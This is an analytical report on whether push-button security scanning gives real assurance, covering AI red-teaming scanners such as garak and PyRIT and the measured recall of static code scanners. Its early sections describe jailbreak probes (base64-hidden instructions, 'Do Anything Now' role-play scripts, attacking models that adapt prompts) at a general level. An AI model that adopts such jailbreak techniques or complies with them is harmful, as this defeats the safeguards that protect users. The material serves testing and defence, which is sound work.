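# Does push-button safety scanning give real assurance or false confidence?

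## What does a push-button scan do, and what would assurance require?

A security scanner is a program that automatically tests software and reports suspected problems. Programmers have run scanners on ordinary code for decades. In the past few years, scanners have also appeared for AI systems, mostly chatbots and software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT. These scanners send a system hundreds or thousands of hostile prompts and score it on how often it misbehaves. This is called automated red teaming, after the "red teams" that play the enemy in military exercises and in computer security. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) covers 16 such tools, ten of them open source.

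Both families are convenient because one command or click starts a test and returns a list of problems, a grade or a dashboard chart. It is harder to establish whether the results justify the confidence people place in them. Researchers have studied how developers use code scanners for much longer than they have studied how anyone uses AI scanners, so some conclusions about the newer tools are inferences from the older ones.

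### Scanners for code

A static scanner reads the source code without running it. It looks for patterns that often accompany flaws, such as a line that pastes a user's text straight into a database query, where an attacker could insert commands. It can cover every line, including code that rarely runs, but it works from an approximation of what the program will do. A dynamic scanner attacks the running program from outside by sending odd or hostile inputs, for example to a web form, and checking the responses for errors and leaks. It tests real behavior, but only in the parts of the program that its inputs reach.

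Nearly all software includes components written by other people. A dependency scanner lists these components with their version numbers and looks each one up in databases of known flaws. It mostly does not check the code that the developers wrote. It cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and a match does not prove that the program uses the faulty part of the component.

AI products need these tools too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video-processing service that Microsoft's red team examined. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, with a flaw that could let an attacker reach the service's internal resources by uploading a crafted video file. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A dependency scanner could plausibly have caught the flaw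 from the version number alone, but hostile chat prompts would have been the wrong way to look for it.

### One AI scan, step by step

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four AI scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* and found the same architecture in each. Two of the four are garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains, and PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which Microsoft's red team wrote for its own operations before releasing it publicly.

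The user chooses whether to scan a bare model or a complete application with its filters and tools. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends in *AI security testing* that testers send attacks to the system's own interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters that protect the system in production. With PyRIT, the user also picks a "scenario", which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* defines as a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring.

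**The scanner sends the attacks.** Some prompts come from a fixed list. The home page for NVIDIA's scanner, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 "probes", each for a particular weakness. One probe asks for malware. Another hides instructions in an encoding such as base64, and another uses the "Do Anything Now" scripts that circulate online and tell a model to play a character without rules. The scanner can also paraphrase or translate the prompts before sending them.

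Other prompts are new for each scan. An attacking model writes a prompt, then uses the reply to write the next one. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) support this method, arguing that fixed lists go stale, partly because developers train their models against published attacks. They trained a small attacking model on conversations in which earlier models had failed, and it drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% (GPT-3.5) to 26.7% (OPT 6.7B). PyRIT can run whole conversations this way, using another model to determine after each reply whether to continue.

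An LLM picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. It writes every prompt, reply and verdict to a log file.

A scan can produce thousands of replies, so software usually judges whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a trained classifier, another LLM or a keyword rule. garak uses a keyword rule for the "Do Anything Now" prompts, searching the reply for strings such as "successfully jailbroken". Many judges produce a number, which a cutoff turns into a yes or no; garak's *Scan evaluation* gives 0.5 as the default. Judges make mistakes, and Brokman and colleagues measured a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks for one of the 2024 scanner versions.

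**The scan computes the attack success rate**, which is the number of attacks the judge marks as successful divided by the number it scored. The rate depends on whether you count replies or prompts. Suppose a scan sends five prompts, collects five replies to each, and gets exactly one harmful reply per prompt. The attack success rate is 5/25, or 20%, but an attacker with five tries per prompt succeeds with 100% of the prompts. Reports from garak include this second figure, labelled hit@5, beside the first because an attacker can keep retrying and needs only one success (garak, *Reporting*). Comparing rates between systems is even riskier. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conclusions people draw from such comparisons often lack support.

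The summary report from garak grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on the raw pass rate and once relative to a sample of other models. According to garak's *Calibration*, a target can fail most of a test and still do very well relative to the sample if the other models failed it too. When the report combines several grades, it keeps the lowest so that a bad result stays visible.

Users can also get a single score, but it makes individual failures harder to see. The formula in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sorts the graded results into two tiers, takes the harmonic mean of each (an average that low values pull down strongly), and weights the first tier double. For example, the first tier might contain ten results, nine with the top grade of 5 and one with the bottom grade of 1, while the second tier contains only 5s. The first tier would average 10 / (9/5 + 1/1), about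 3.6, and the final score would be 4.0 out of 5, which looks respectable even though the system got the lowest grade on an important test.

Commercial products follow the same steps with a more polished interface. *AI Red Teaming*, from the security company Dreadnode, describes a service in which the user types what to test in plain English and a software agent selects from more than 100 attack strategies, runs them and scores the replies. A dashboard summarizes all the tests so far, showing total findings, attack success rates, a breakdown by severity, and how many attacks ended in a full breach, a partial one or a refusal. Executives get a PDF that maps the results to well-known security frameworks, for use in "go/no-go decisions". Engineers can open any finding and read the exact prompt and reply behind it.

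Reviewers can also overrule the judge in Dreadnode's product, and when they relabel a finding, every figure on the dashboard updates to match. This is sensible, but it means the figure in the executive's PDF depends on whether anyone reviewed the findings, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether anyone did.

### The case for automation

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that this volume had made fully manual testing impractical. When introducing its automated red-teaming agent, Microsoft argued that few firms have the money or experts to have people attack every application and repeat the attacks whenever someone changes the model or the prompt. The agent, described in Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, packages PyRIT as a hosted service that runs scans, computes the attack success rate and produces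 a scorecard.

Retesting is probably the strongest part of the case. AI applications change often, and a small edit to the instructions that a developer gives a model can alter its behavior in places the developer was not thinking about. OWASP recommends rerunning the tests regularly, and at a minimum before deployment. A scan that starts with a single command can run inside the automated pipeline that builds and ships each new version. It can also send exactly the same prompts before and after a repair, which a human tester working from memory will not manage. (The scanner has to stay the same too. The developers of garak warn that its overall score usually gets worse from one version of the tool to the next, even when the target has not changed.)

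Another reason to automate testing is that a system can respond differently to the same attack. If it complies one time in fifty, a tester who tries the attack once and gets a refusal learns little. Estimating how likely a failure is requires repeating the attack many times, which is tedious to do by hand.

For many teams, the realistic alternative to a scan is no test at all. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) opens with a team that has already shipped an internal chatbot when the security staff ask whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it (talk it out of its safety rules). If a scan of that chatbot produces a harmful reply, and a person reads and confirms it, the team knows without any statistics that the system can fail in that way.

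None of this requires the scan to replace people, and the builders of these tools mostly don't propose that it should. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that LLM judges work well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialized fields like medicine and cybersecurity. They also leave humans to decide which risks are worth testing.

### Counting a scanner's mistakes

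A finding is a suspected problem that a scanner reports. A false positive is a finding that is not a real problem, and a false negative is a real problem that the scanner does not report. The table gives invented counts for a scan of 1,000 attacks, after which a careful person reads every reply and checks the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: attack succeeded | Judge: attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
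| Attack really succeeded | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Attack really failed | 20 (false positives) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of findings that are real, is 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall, the share of real problems that the scanner reports, is 40 of 50, or 80%. The dashboard for this scan would show an attack success rate of 6%, while the true rate is 5%. The two rates are close only because the false findings and missed attacks partly cancel out. A reader of the dashboard could not tell that a third of the findings are wrong or that a fifth of the successful attacks are missing. When a scan reports no findings, precision is undefined, and the reliability of the result depends on recall.

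Recall, however, has two meanings here. The formulas in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* match the ones above, but the developers apply them to the judge. They take replies whose correct labels they already have and count how many of the harmful ones the judge catches. They have not done this for every judge, and where the measurements are missing, garak calculates the error margins it prints beside its attack success rates as if the judge never made mistakes.

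The recall of the scan as a whole, meaning the share of real problems it finds, is a separate quantity and much harder to measure. If none of the 1,000 prompts probes a weakness, that weakness produces no harmful reply and never enters the table, even with a perfect judge. Calculating the scan's recall would require knowing how many problems exist, and Derczynski and colleagues hold that nobody can know this for LLMs, even for a single model. Users of code scanners face the same difficulty with any real program.

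### From a clean scan to a safe system

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, in a stated claim about a system. False confidence is confidence in a claim beyond what the evidence justifies. The same scan can therefore provide assurance of a narrow claim and encourage false confidence in a broad one.

When a scan runs 1,000 attacks and reports no findings, the claim that this test set produced no failures that the judge recognized is about as well supported as any claim about software can be, because the log contains every reply. People want to establish a broader claim, that the system is safe to release.

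Part of the gap between a scan and assurance is statistical. Even if the 1,000 attacks were independent random draws from the attacks the system will face in use, and the judge were perfect, a system that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass the whole scan about one time in twenty, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05. So after a clean result, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to nearly 0.4%. That may be good enough for a customer who asks one question a week, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against a system that fails 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

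The generous assumption is also false. The prompts come from a tool's library or from an attacking model that tends to produce certain kinds of prompts, while real attackers choose theirs after looking at the system. A tester also learns less from five replies to one prompt than from single replies to five different prompts. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to the tool's attacks, and how far it applies to anyone else's is a matter of judgment.

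Assurance also depends on what the scan tested. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For AI agents, it also asks them to decide in advance how much a test must cover and to report the threats they did not test as findings. Unlike most dashboards, a report that did this would show the gaps next to the score.

Even a complete and accurate list of failures would not settle whether a system is safe. Under OWASP's procedure, a system fails the test when the harm from an attack is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is, and that depends on what the system is for. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same LLM could help with creative writing or summarize patient records. A scan of the model alone would give both uses the same score, although the second is clearly more dangerous. Conversely, a system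 with a dozen confirmed findings may be fit for release if none of them could hurt anybody. Someone has to decide which harms are tolerable, and the scanner only supplies the list of failures.

Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity, and explains that scores from different probes are not comparable. The tool's developers offer a single overall score only for people who absolutely must have one, and they call relying on it in place of the full report a security risk, without exceptions. A manager who receives only the score may never see these warnings.

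A scan can support many useful claims well if they are narrower than "safe to release". For example, it can support the claim that each attack that worked last month failed in all 50 attempts on the version about to ship, provided that somebody has checked the judge's accuracy on a sample of the replies. Developers routinely make similarly narrow claims about ordinary code.

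## How much does a clean code scan tell a developer?

A clean scan can be evidence that code has no serious flaws. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on the scanner's recall, which is the share of actual flaws it finds. Nobody can count every flaw in a real program, so researchers estimate recall from publicly known flaws. They run the scanner on the version of the program from before a flaw was fixed and check whether any finding points to the flaw's location.

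### Recall on real flaws

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested six scanners on 192 published flaws in 27 open-source programs, nearly all written in C. What counts as catching a flaw is debatable, so they tried four rules. The most lenient accepted any finding in any function the flaw affected, even if the finding described a different problem. Under this rule, the best scanner, a commercial product, missed 47% of the flaws. Under the strictest rule, a scanner had to flag every affected function and name the right class of flaw, and the best one missed 80%.

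Scanners for Java did worse. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free scanners on 165 open-source programs, each with one published flaw. A finding counted if it was in the right method (a Java function) and named the right type of flaw. The best scanner caught 21 of the 165 flaws, or 12.7%. All seven together caught 13 of the 40 high-severity flaws and 32 of the 120 medium-severity ones, so they were not much better at catching the more serious flaws.

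*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 320 published flaws in programs written in Rust, a newer language with built-in protection against memory errors. Each scanner missed more than 90% of the flaws, partly because the flaws belonged to 84 types and the broadest scanner covers 18. That excuses the tools somewhat, but it doesn't help a developer who sees a clean result and doesn't know which types the scanner covers.

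Recall measured on one set of programs also does not carry over to another. Researchers have measured the recall of CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, on at least five collections of flaws, with results from 7% to 39%. One is Li and colleagues' collection of Java programs. Two more come from papers that present competing methods, *QLCoder* (2025) and *QLPro* (2025), whose researchers had no reason to overstate CodeQL's recall. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used code written by language models, and people checked each sample for one particular type of flaw. Tang, Zhang and Cai assembled by far the largest collection, from 1,116 C and C++ projects, for *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026).

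| Collection | CodeQL's recall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 165 published flaws in Java programs | 6.7% | Li and colleagues |
| 130 published flaws | 20.0% | *QLCoder* |
| 9,863 vulnerable versions of C and C++ code | 20.7% | Tang and colleagues |
| AI-written code samples | 34% | *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* |
| 62 published flaws | 38.7% | *QLPro* |

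The collections differ in language, CodeQL version and what counts as a detection, so the spread in recall doesn't show that anyone measured badly. Because recall varies, a developer can't assume that a published figure for CodeQL will hold for a new project.

The result in the third row is worse than it looks, because CodeQL flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code. When Tang and colleagues ran it on repaired versions of the same kind of code, it flagged 21.3% of them, compared with 20.7% of the vulnerable versions. Semgrep, a popular open-source scanner, flagged 47.9% of the repaired versions and 46.5% of the vulnerable ones. Of the seven setups they tried, only the 2024 release of Meta's scanner Infer flagged clearly more vulnerable versions than repaired ones (10.2% against 5.1%). Most of the findings seem to have concerned something in the files other than the repaired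 vulnerability. When Tang and colleagues inspected the cases where scores had dropped most from one year to another, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings touched a line that the repair had changed.

This comparison is a demanding test of the scanners because a repair may change only a few lines, and the repaired version may contain other flaws that the scanner rightly reports. But it is the right comparison for judging whether a clean scan is evidence that a particular flaw is absent. In this test it was not, since about 50% of all the versions were vulnerable, and so were about 50% of the versions in which CodeQL found nothing.

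In a similar check by Li and colleagues, SpotBugs with a security plug-in flagged 17 of 165 flaws, but it still reported 16 of those 17 after they were repaired. Counting such findings as detections overstates recall.

However, recall on published flaws probably understates the share of all programming mistakes that scanners catch. A flaw is published only if it got past the developers' pre-release checks, possibly including the scanner under test. If a scanner flags a dangerous line and the programmer fixes it before release, no database records the catch. For code that has already been through the usual checks, though, published flaws are closer to what the developer should worry about.

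### Why artificial tests give higher numbers

Lipp and colleagues note that many earlier evaluations report detection rates around 80%. Those evaluations mostly used small test programs with planted flaws. In one of them, Infer caught an average of 79% of the flaws across four categories.

Li and colleagues measured the gap by also running their seven scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial collection of 2,740 test cases, about half of them harmless. Contrast had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 84.4%. On the 165 real flaws, Contrast did worst of the seven, catching between one and three depending on the counting rule.

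Their code samples show how this happens. In one artificial test, the program reads a file name from a browser cookie and opens that file a few lines later, with no steps in between. An attacker could put the path of a private file in the cookie. In a real flaw of the same type, one method receives a path, cleans it up incompletely and stores it in a variable. A different method later reads the variable and uses the path to find a file. To catch this, a scanner has to follow the data from one method to the other and detect that the cleaning is inadequate.

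Li and colleagues then examined the 117 flaws that all seven scanners had missed. Only three were of a type that no scanner had a rule for. For at least three quarters of the 117, the scanners had relevant rules, but these were too crude for the code in question. So a list of the flaw types a scanner "supports" is a poor guide to what it will catch.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used bug reports from three Java scanners to examine the causes of 350 errors that the scanners' developers had confirmed and fixed. In 29% of cases, the scanner did not handle some feature of the language or of a standard library. In others, the written rule was wrong, or the scanner did not do what the rule specified.

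Of the 350 errors in the collection, 270 were false positives and 80 were false negatives. These counts don't show that false negatives are rarer, because users can see and report a false positive, but a missed flaw gives them no warning to report. For SonarQube, the collection has 100 false positives and three false negatives from more than four years of reports, but SonarQube missed 156 of 165 real flaws in Li and colleagues' test.

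Research papers about new scanners do not establish how reliable the scanners are. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 scanners from the research literature and 347 evaluations of them. Researchers typically tested the scanners on collections of programs they had put together themselves, which Hermann and colleagues judge too small for a robust assessment. Many papers did not report their scanner's limitations.

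### Code that the scanner did not analyze

A clean result can also mean that the scanner never properly read the code. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, every Semgrep run ended with a success status, but 79% of the cases produced messages about code that Semgrep could not parse or rules that timed out. In 109 cases it scanned no files. Someone who looks only at the final status and the number of findings cannot tell such a run from a thorough one.

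Sometimes a scanner's failure is obvious. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL on one group of programs for more than two weeks, with several retries, and got no output. They scored CodeQL as having caught nothing in those programs. That is fair to a user who needs an answer, but it lowers CodeQL's recall for a reason unrelated to the quality of its rules.

Scanner developers also leave code out on purpose. *CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes examples among scanners that look for misuse of encryption. CogniCrypt does not report problems in certain third-party libraries because its developers expected such reports to add false positives, and CryptoGuard left out core Android libraries until recently for the same reason. *CauSec* lists 57 assumptions of this general kind, collected from 20 papers, and notes that developers rarely test them. Leaving code out may be sensible,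 since false positives burden users, but a clean result then covers less code than the user probably thinks.

### Running several scanners

Running several scanners catches more flaws than running one. In tests by Lipp and colleagues, the best single scanner missed 47% of the flaws under the lenient rule and 80% under the strict rule, while the best combination missed 30% and 69%. In Li and colleagues' tests on Java, the best scanner found 12.7% of the flaws, and all seven together found 29.1%.

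Combining scanners helps less than it would if they missed flaws independently. Based on how many flaws each Java scanner caught alone, seven scanners with independent misses would have caught about 37% together. Their findings overlap because they look for similar patterns, and a flaw that is hard for one to detect tends to be hard for the others.

The best C combination also flagged an extra 15% of all functions, about 8,300 in this collection. Under the lenient rule it caught 34 more flaws, so a developer would have to inspect roughly 240 extra functions for each extra flaw caught.

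Changing one scanner's settings can improve detection more than adding other scanners. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which editing Semgrep's configuration raised its detection rate from 15.3% to 44.7% of 170 flaws. The researchers who ran it reported that the edited version outperformed a suite of scanners and produced fewer warnings. But users often leave the settings unchanged. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, surveyed developers who use code scanners and found that 59% ran only one, 54% had never configured its rules, and 40% had neither run a second scanner nor configured any rules. Among people with less than a year's experience of scanners, 6 of 32 had configured one.

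Developers can also add a language model. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a paper on a benchmark named after the scanner vendor Snyk, summarizes earlier comparisons in which language models caught more flaws than ordinary scanners but raised more false positives, so each offset some of the other's weaknesses. It also describes a test with 500 real flaws, 27 language models and four ordinary scanners. The testers gave the models a type of weakness and asked which files contained it, and the best system had an F1 score of 0.229 out of 1. Models improve quickly and this figure may become outdated, but so far adding one does not make a clean result strong evidence that code is safe.

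### From recall to the chance of a flaw

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 software components have a serious flaw. A scanner flags half of the flawed components and, for simplicity, none of the sound ones. It flags 15 components and passes 85, of which 15 are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a component has a serious flaw from 30% to about 18% (15/85).

More generally, let *p* be the chance of a flaw before the scan, *r* the chance that the scanner flags a flawed component, and *f* the chance that it flags a sound one. Then

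P(flaw given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table below shows how the answer changes with recall when *p* is 30% and *f* is zero. Three of its rows use recall figures from the tests above.

| Recall | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 12.7% (best Java scanner) | 27% |
| 29.1% (all seven Java scanners) | 23% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 70% (best C combination, lenient rule) | 11% |
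| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Lowering the chance below 5% would require a recall of about 88%, and none of the scanners above comes near that on real flaws. At the recall of the best Java scanner, a clean result barely lowers that chance.

All of these figures are best cases, because real scanners also flag some sound code. These false positives make a clean result less reassuring, because they remove sound components from the group that passes and so leave flawed ones as a larger share of it. If the scanner in the example also flagged 20% of the sound components, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 21% instead of 18%. If it flagged 50% of them, the same share as of the flawed ones, the chance would stay at 30% and the scan would be useless.

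People found the target flaw in 39% of the AI-written code samples in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. The reported precision and recall imply that a clean result from CodeQL lowered the chance of that flaw to about 32%, and one from Semgrep to about 30%. Semgrep's recall was much higher (54% against 34%), but most of that benefit was lost because it also flagged about a third of the sound samples, while CodeQL flagged about a ninth.

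Developers seldom know *p* for their own code, but they can still reason about odds, because a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). With a recall of 50% and no false positives, a clean result halves the odds. With CodeQL's figures from Tang and colleagues, it multiplies them by 1.01. If a careful team's components each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a clean result from the scanner with 50% recall lowers that chance to 2.6%. That may well be acceptable, but the risk is low mostly because of the team's care rather than the scan.

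### How practitioners choose scanners and allow for their limits

For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners, including developers, managers and an engineer who works on automobile sensors, for about an hour each. Half had answered an earlier survey and half came through the researchers' professional contacts, so the interviews show how some practitioners reason but not how common any view is in the industry.

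Nearly all the participants feared false negatives more than false positives. The sensor engineer, whose company can lose millions to a single bug, said, "I don't care if there are 10 false positives." Another would have accepted five false positives to avoid one missed flaw. This goes against a common view among researchers that developers will abandon a scanner if more than about 20% of its findings are false. But one participant had told a former employer that a scanner with 80% false positives was a waste of time.

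Despite this fear of missed flaws, only the sensor engineer described choosing a scanner by testing what it missed. His team started with 10 to 15 scanners, cut the list to four and ran those on its own benchmark. Six participants had chosen by popularity, good documentation or ease of use, and four by what they or a colleague already knew. Others mentioned cost, pressure from managers or regulation. Participants who knew of public benchmarks mostly distrusted them because they thought the benchmarks were too basic or that vendors had filled them with odd cases that suited their own products. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this distrust was justified, but the participants mostly hadn't replaced the benchmarks with anything else.

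The developers knew that scanners miss things, but they usually expected manual code review to catch the rest, so they were not very worried about defects in the scanners. When they noticed a miss, they did not always report it. Some could not share the code because it was confidential, and some had reported problems before and got no useful response. An engineer at a large company said that his colleagues never checked whether their tools had missed anything.

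Ami and colleagues call this a paradox, because the same people said they used scanners to make up for the blind spots of manual review. It need not be one, because two imperfect checks can compensate for each other if they miss different flaws. If a scanner catches half of the flaws and a reviewer independently catches half of the rest, only a quarter get through. Relying on both fails if they miss the same flaws, or if a clean scan makes the reviewer less careful.

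It also fails if nobody does the second check. In the survey by Bennett and colleagues, 772 of 1,003 developers had used manual review to look for security flaws, so most seem able to do that check by hand. Using a second scanner was less common, with 59% running only one.

### Overconfidence, shown and assumed

Ami and colleagues conclude that practitioners are "unreasonably optimistic" about scanners and may have a false sense of security. Some of the people they interviewed did trust scanners without having checked them. One participant, asked why he expected his tools to catch everything within their scope, said this was a belief and cited user ratings and the tools' star counts on GitHub.

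That is trust without good evidence, but it isn't necessarily too much trust. To show overconfidence, someone would have to ask developers what share of flaws they expect a scanner to catch, then measure the share it catches on the same code. Ami and colleagues did not do this. Their finding that participants believe scanners "should or do" catch everything within their claimed scope is also a little ambiguous, because it mixes a wish with a prediction. If participants meant it as a prediction, it was too optimistic for the Java scanners that Li and colleagues tested, which missed most flaws even when they had rules for them.

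The survey by Bennett and colleagues has the same limitation. Of 175 scanner users, 78% said they used scanners because scanners are good at detecting flaws. But 53% rated them only "moderately effective", and 42% chose "very" or "extremely" effective. None of these labels corresponds to a number. A developer who knows that a scanner catches one flaw in five might still call it moderately effective because a scan takes so little effort.

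The largest loss that the sensor engineer described to Ami and colleagues came after managers decided that a change was too minor to need the company's two scanners. The change contained a flaw that cost a couple of million and that, he said, static analysis could have caught.

### Automation bias

Psychology provides better evidence that an automated aid can make people less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own checks. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by "fixing" sound code because a scanner flagged it. The danger after a clean scan is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out.

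In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event more often than students who never had an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

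Mammography is a closer parallel to code review than students watching gauges. Trained readers search X-ray images for signs of cancer, and software marks suspicious areas. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared readers who saw the software's marks with readers who did not. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers who saw its output did worse. Neither experiment involved programmers, so applying the results to code reviewers who see a clean scan is an inference. It seems reasonable because these reviewers also search a large amount of material for rare problems after software has found nothing.

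The effect would not have to be extreme to cancel out the benefit of scanning. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 components are flawed. If a careful reviewer working alone catches 70% of the flawed ones, nine get through. A scanner with 50% recall that goes first catches 15 and leaves 15 for the reviewer. If the reviewer stays just as careful, and the flaws the scanner missed are no harder for a person to see, only four or five get through. But if the clean results make the reviewer relax and catch only 30% of the remaining flawed components, 10 or 11 get through, which is more than with no scanner. In this example, scanning reduces the number that get through only if the reviewer still catches more than 40% of the flawed components the scanner missed.

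## Why are so many findings ignored or left unfixed?

A scanner's finding makes software safer only if people act on it. Someone has to read it, check that it is real, decide that it is worth fixing, write the fix and test it. Users then have to install the new version. Findings drop out at every step, some for good reasons, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how many were fixed.

Nearly all the evidence about these losses comes from scans of ordinary code. This includes the biggest recent case, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used AI to look for flaws in conventional software. Conclusions about scans of chatbots and agents are mostly inferences.

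### Findings that developers stop reading

*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on the use of static scanners. Over two-thirds cited false positives as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as cited poor output, the next most common complaint. Many scanners write their results in formats meant for other programs to read, and a single file can run to thousands of lines. Other papers mentioned long setup, interruptions to normal work, and the effort of fixing a problem when the scanner doesn't suggest how.

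Some of the papers describe teams that install a scanner, find that it needs regular attention, and use it less and less until it no longer serves its purpose. This is alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many unhelpful findings. The review shows that researchers repeatedly encounter alert fatigue, but it counts papers and doesn't measure what share of findings developers skip for this reason.

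In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought scanners were worth using, but false positives and the way scanners present warnings put them off. In *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (2020), Smith, Do and Murphy-Hill studied the usability of four security scanners and found problems ranging from workflows that did not support developers to displays that did not scale. Developers can therefore leave a correct finding unfixed because they can't work out what to do with it.

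This need not conflict with the fear of missed flaws that Ami and colleagues found among practitioners. Someone can prefer ten false positives to one missed flaw and still stop reading carefully after forty false positives in a row.

### What counts as a false positive

Most scanners let users suppress a finding, which hides it from later reports. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, searched 1,425 open-source Java projects for suppressed warnings from FindBugs and its successor SpotBugs. They then took two samples, totalling 708 suppressions, and read the code behind each one to work out why developers had hidden the warning.

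Only 4% to 5% of the findings were false positives in the narrow sense that the scanner had misidentified the code. Between 61% and 68% were "unactionable", meaning that the code matched the scanner's description but did not need to change, for example because it was test code or another program had generated it. The remaining 27% to 34% were real problems that the developers had put off, and more than half of these looked easy to fix.

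False positives are the most common complaint in the literature, but they accounted for only about one in twenty of the suppressions. Most of this discrepancy comes from how the term is defined. A developer who has spent fifteen minutes on a warning about harmless test code will probably call it a false positive. If the term covers every finding that is not a real problem, it includes most of the "unactionable" findings, and roughly two-thirds of the suppressions were false positives.

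These samples provide little evidence about security warnings. Most of the warnings concerned style, bad practice and correctness, and security warnings made up 4% of the suppressions in configuration files. Liargkovas and colleagues take the low share as a promising sign that developers treat security warnings more seriously, but few of the projects used the plug-in that adds most of the security checks, so there may have been few such warnings to suppress. The study also leaves out findings that nobody read, because suppressing a finding takes a deliberate decision.

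Suppression affects later scans too. A scan can come back clean because somebody hid the findings years ago, for reasons that no longer apply.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 findings with a precision of 20%, and checking each one takes 15 minutes. Checking them all takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work, and yields 200 real flaws. That is 75 minutes of checking per real flaw, not counting repair time.

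This could be excellent value for a company that can lose millions to one bug, but the person checking the findings spends 200 of the 250 hours on false positives. Someone who checks ten findings at random has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of seeing no real flaws, and might reasonably give up on a report that contains 200.

Few teams have 250 hours to spare. A team with 50 hours can check 200 findings and will find about 40 real flaws if it picks at random. Suppose it switches to a scanner with better recall, which reports 3,000 findings, 300 of them real flaws. In the same 50 hours, the team would find only about 20, so it would be worse off despite the better recall.

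This calculation also applies beyond code, such as when a team has to read every chatbot reply flagged by an automated red-teaming tool. Long conversations may well take more than 15 minutes each to review.

### Why a better scanner can lengthen the queue

After a team checks its findings, it still has to fix the valid ones. If 300 valid findings arrive each month and the team fixes 100, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. Clearing it would take two more years even if no new findings arrived. With a better scanner that produces 450 valid findings a month, the backlog would reach 4,200 after a year, and the team would still have fixed only 1,200 flaws.

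A longer backlog doesn't make the software less safe, since the flaws were there before the scanner found them. The better scanner can help if the team can tell which findings matter. Suppose 10% of valid findings are dangerous, and the old scanner finds 30 dangerous flaws a month while the new one finds 45. A team that fixes the worst flaws first can fix all the dangerous ones with either scanner, but a team that picks at random fixes only 10 of them a month with either.

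The benefit of finding more flaws depends heavily on how well someone ranks them. It also depends on whether attackers can run a similar scanner, since they may then find the flaws in the backlog before the team fixes them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The maintainers who look after the code in these projects are often volunteers.

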